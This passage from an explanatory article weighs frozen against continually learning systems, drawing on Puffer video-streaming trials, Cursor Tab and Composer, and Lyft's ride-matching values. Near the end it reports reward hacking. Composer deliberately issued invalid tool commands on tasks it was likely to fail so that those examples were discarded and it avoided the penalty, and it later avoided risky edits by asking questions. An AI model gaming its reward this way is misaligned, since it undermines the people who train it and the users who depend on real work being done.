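| BBA, simple buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.56 | 32.1 minutes |
| Pensieve, reinforcement learning | 0.17% | 16.26 | 31.6 minutes |
| Cautious version of the planner | 0.12% | 16.01 | 31.0 minutes |

Video stalled about 10% less with Pensieve than with the simple rule, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and Pensieve's picture quality was worse. The cautious planner had the least stalling but the worst picture quality.

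Pensieve's developers had reported that it beat the simple rule and both planners in emulated networks and on some real ones. In Yan and colleagues' own emulator, which replayed recorded connection speeds, Pensieve stalled least, but that ranking didn't hold for real viewers. A version of Fugu trained in the emulator performed far worse on the live site than every other controller. The LCPO results described earlier came from recorded workloads, so they would also need to be checked in live use.

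The comparison was not quite even. Pensieve maximised the amount of data per second, while the other four had information on the picture quality of each version of the coming chunks. Pensieve's training recordings also had a different spread of network speeds from Puffer's, so Yan and colleagues retrained it on recordings from Puffer and ran another trial in January 2020. Pensieve improved but was still significantly worse than both the simple rule and Fugu.

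Only 4% of streams stalled, so a few bad connections can shift a controller's average. Even with at least 2.5 years of viewing per controller, the 95% confidence interval for stalling was between ±13% and ±21% of the average. Earlier papers claimed total improvements of 3% to 25%, some from experiments that lasted hours or days.

The same noise limits how fast a controller could learn from live viewers. Yan and colleagues calculate that telling apart two controllers whose true performance differs by 15% takes about two years of viewing. Puffer averaged about 60 simultaneous streams, so it needed at least 12 days to collect that much. The researchers believe YouTube has more than 60 million simultaneous streams, so it would collect the same amount in about a second, but a second is too short to observe stalls that take minutes to develop.

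Two earlier prediction methods assumed that a connection stays at one of a few speeds and then jumps to another. Yan and colleagues did not observe such distinct speeds in Puffer's data, so agents that wait for a clear change point may work poorly on real connections.

### What retraining on fresh data added

Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu's predictor every day on the previous 14 days of data. To test whether this helped, they randomly assigned viewers to either the current version or one frozen in February, March, April or May 2019. Across 490,596 streams, they found no measurable benefit from daily retraining, even compared with versions up to 11 months old, and called the practice "overkill".

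The frozen versions could still respond to fast change because, like the agents with fixed weights described earlier, they adapted through recent history. Their inputs included current measurements of the connection and the sizes and arrival times of the last eight chunks, about 16 seconds of video. Retraining could add only what this history left out, such as a gradual shift in the kinds of connection that viewers used.

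Retraining helped slightly over a longer period. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) examined almost 900 days of Puffer data. Compared with the version frozen in February 2019, daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and reduced stalling by about 4% on average. However, the retrained version stalled half as much as the frozen one in some months and twice as much in others.

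Dietmüller and colleagues blame Fugu's random selection of training data, which produced many samples from ordinary connections and few from the rare ones that cause stalls. Doubling the number of random samples made almost no difference. Their system, Memento, measures how crowded each region of the data is and is more likely to discard samples from crowded regions. It retrains only when its stored data cover enough new regions.

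In a 292-day live trial, Memento retrained four times in the first eight days and three times in the following nine months. Its video stalled 14% less than the frozen version's, and its image quality was about 0.1% worse. Viewers watched about 10.8 years of video on each version. If stalling was as variable as in 2019, the margin of error on the difference is roughly ±9% to ±14%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Memento's training data was both newer and better chosen, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. Daily retraining on random samples produced only a small gain, which suggests that choosing the data well mattered more than having newer data, but that gain was measured mostly in an earlier period.

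A variant of Memento that always discarded samples from the most crowded region kept accumulating rare ones, many of them noise. It retrained 14 times and its picture quality was 4.4% worse, so rare samples also need some chance of being discarded.

Reinforcement learning has since done much better on Puffer. In *Plume*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a controller called Gelato on replayed recordings. They sorted the recordings into groups and trained Gelato more on the groups from which it could learn most. Over more than a year on the live site, Gelato's improvements in picture quality and stalling were statistically significant, and it stalled 78% less than Fugu. Yan and colleagues' finding that a simple rule beats reinforcement learning therefore no longer holds in general.

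A simpler experiment shows why the choice of recordings matters. In one two-month sample, fewer than 6.5% of the recordings had an average speed too low for the best picture. When Patel and colleagues drew slow and fast recordings equally often, performance improved on slow connections without getting worse elsewhere. Replaying the most surprising transitions more often helped little, because the agent still seldom acted on a slow connection. Gelato's success is evidence for broad training before release, but it doesn't rule out a further gain from updates, because the trial didn't compare Gelato with a version of itself that kept updating, only with other controllers.

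### The argument that freezing only delays the problem

Behdin and colleagues make the strongest case for learning during use. They limit it to what they call measurable deployment, in which an agent can't reach the best policy but still receives trustworthy reward signals after release, such as clicks, completed rides and accepted suggestions.

They argue that if the world is too large for any policy within the agent's reach to be best in every situation it will meet, a frozen policy will eventually do worse than one the agent could have learned. This shortfall shows up in the reward signal, but a frozen agent does not learn from it. Retraining restores performance only temporarily, so train-then-fix "only delays" the problem. In their demonstration, a simulated pendulum's joint slowly rusts. As friction increases, a frozen policy fails, while a continual learner keeps performing well.

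How much a delay is worth depends on how fast performance declines. Suppose it falls by r points a day after each retraining, and one retraining costs as much as losing c points for a day. Retraining every T days then loses, on average,

rT/2 + c/T

points, which is smallest when T = √(2c/r). With c = 5 and r = 0.1, the best interval is 10 days and the loss is 1 point. If performance declines a hundred times more slowly, the best interval is 100 days and the loss is 0.1 points. Delaying the problem may then be a perfectly good solution.

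Behdin and colleagues accept part of this. They advise engineers to ask whether performance degrades without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. Judging by the 2019 evidence, Puffer's predictor would not have met the first condition. It is an imperfect counterexample because it learned from recorded arrival times instead of rewards, but researchers did compare frozen copies directly with updated ones, which is the test needed to evaluate the argument.

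They also agree that periodic retraining can count as continual learning if the agent itself triggers it. They object to relying on people to decide when and how the agent should change. Memento falls between the two positions because it seldom retrains, but a rule rather than a person determines when it does.

### Cursor Tab

The first of their two main commercial examples is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

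0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should stay silent when p is below 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers were interrupted less often. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

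Acceptance is also an incomplete measure of usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* warns that focusing heavily on acceptance can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted text stays in the code.

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The training method needs data from the version it is updating, so each update makes the earlier data stale, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge. The short cycle doesn't mean that programmers' habits change every two hours.

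The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of continual learning. It is between a new model and an older one, and a single period of the same training, followed by freezing, might have produced the same improvement. Repeated updates can help because the world keeps changing, or because the model still had more to learn when it was released. To distinguish these explanations, Cursor could freeze a copy of the model, randomly assign some users to it, and see whether the gap between it and the updated model widens over the following weeks.

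*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. In comparison tests with users, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These figures measure what further training added, but not how quickly a frozen version would have become outdated.

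### Lyft's matching system

Lyft's system comes closer to learning without pause. Every few seconds, the company matches waiting riders with available drivers. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how it estimates the value V(s) of a driver in situation s, meaning what that driver can expect to earn over the next few hours. If drivers starting in Oakland at 7 a.m. earn $225 on average, that is the value of being there at that time. After each matching round, the system updates its estimates:

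V(s) ← V(s) + α( r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s) ).

Here r is the fare, d the length of the trip, s′ the driver's situation at the destination, γ the discount factor and α the learning rate. The system favours matches that leave drivers where they are likely to earn more, so it gives a higher value to a trip to an airport that is short of drivers.

Lyft tested the new system by switching it on and off in each region and comparing the periods. It couldn't give the system to only half its riders, because both halves would share the same drivers. The order was partly random, and the second week reversed the first week's assignments. After each switch, most measures took two to three hours to settle, so the periods had to last more than four hours.

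With the new system on, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. The figure of more than $30 million a year in added revenue was projected from these tests using Lyft's internal models.

The tests compared the new system with one that ignored where a trip would leave the driver, so the gain could have come from planning ahead, from constant updates or from both. Azagirre and colleagues' graphs suggest that a fixed table of driver values could capture much of the pattern, since the values rise and fall with the hour and the day of the week. Only the differences between one week and the next would require updates.

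Earlier ride-hailing systems used such frozen values, sometimes for a week at a time. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* likewise describes a learned value function that the company retrains periodically. A trial with a third group that used Lyft's values from the previous week would show how much the constant updates add.

### Outages and demand shocks

Frequent updates don't guarantee a fast response to a sudden event. Suppose a popular software library changes overnight and Cursor Tab starts suggesting outdated code. At its average rate, the system would handle 25 to 33 million requests before completing one update cycle, and one update might not be enough. A half-hour outage would end before the next version arrived. Within a cycle, the model can respond only to the programmer's code it receives as input.

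Lyft's estimates can change faster. If α were 0.01 and a value were updated every four seconds, the weight of the old estimate would halve in under five minutes. But the target for each update includes V(s′), which may also be out of date, and drivers still have to travel. After a concert, the system might detect the shortage of drivers within minutes but have no riders heading towards the venue whose trips would bring drivers there. The market took two to three hours to settle, which is a better guide to its response time than the few seconds between updates.

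In one example from Azagirre and colleagues, estimated driver values in Miami followed a demand shock. They rose above the previous week's values on New Year's Eve, when demand increased and drivers were scarce, and returned to similar levels near the end of the week. The example doesn't show whether riders were better served than they would have been with frozen values. The date of the shock was also known in advance, so a frozen system could have prepared for it too.

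The Covid-19 pandemic was a larger and less predictable shock. Lyft concluded from it that its algorithms had to adapt better, and began the project in early 2020. The system did not fully launch until late 2021, so it never faced the initial collapse in demand.

Puffer also had surges during events such as the Super Bowl, when its load rose to more than 20 times the usual level. The main results pool these periods with ordinary viewing, so they provide little evidence about which controller copes best with a surge.

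### Why operators distrust systems that update themselves

Azagirre and colleagues write that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself in real time. An online learner responds to any change around it, including changes that other teams make to prices or driver incentives, so its effects can spread through the company. Lyft's first version overlooked some complexities of the market and made a significant number of poor matches. Kellogg Insight (2023) quotes Sébastien Martin, one of the researchers behind the system, on the difficulty of winning support for it: "you give away a lot of control".

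Partly for this reason, Lyft chose a simple model over deep neural networks, which the team considered too opaque to update live in such a critical system. The model adds up separate values for places, times and vehicle types.

Engineers can test a frozen policy thoroughly before release and list the ways it fails. Behdin and colleagues reply that those tests become less useful as the world changes, and that human intervention carries its own risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves. Their argument is strongest where conditions drift. If a frozen version still performs well after 11 months, most of its original tests probably still apply.

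Learning from live rewards also gives a system repeated chances to exploit mistakes in the reward. Composer's training at first discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so it avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It made edits much less often until Cursor's staff noticed and changed the reward.

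Cursor runs each new version of Composer through a set of tests before release. Lyft's values change every few seconds, too often for anyone to test each update. But the values can only affect the weights in a matching problem, so learning can't change the rule that each driver gets at most one rider.
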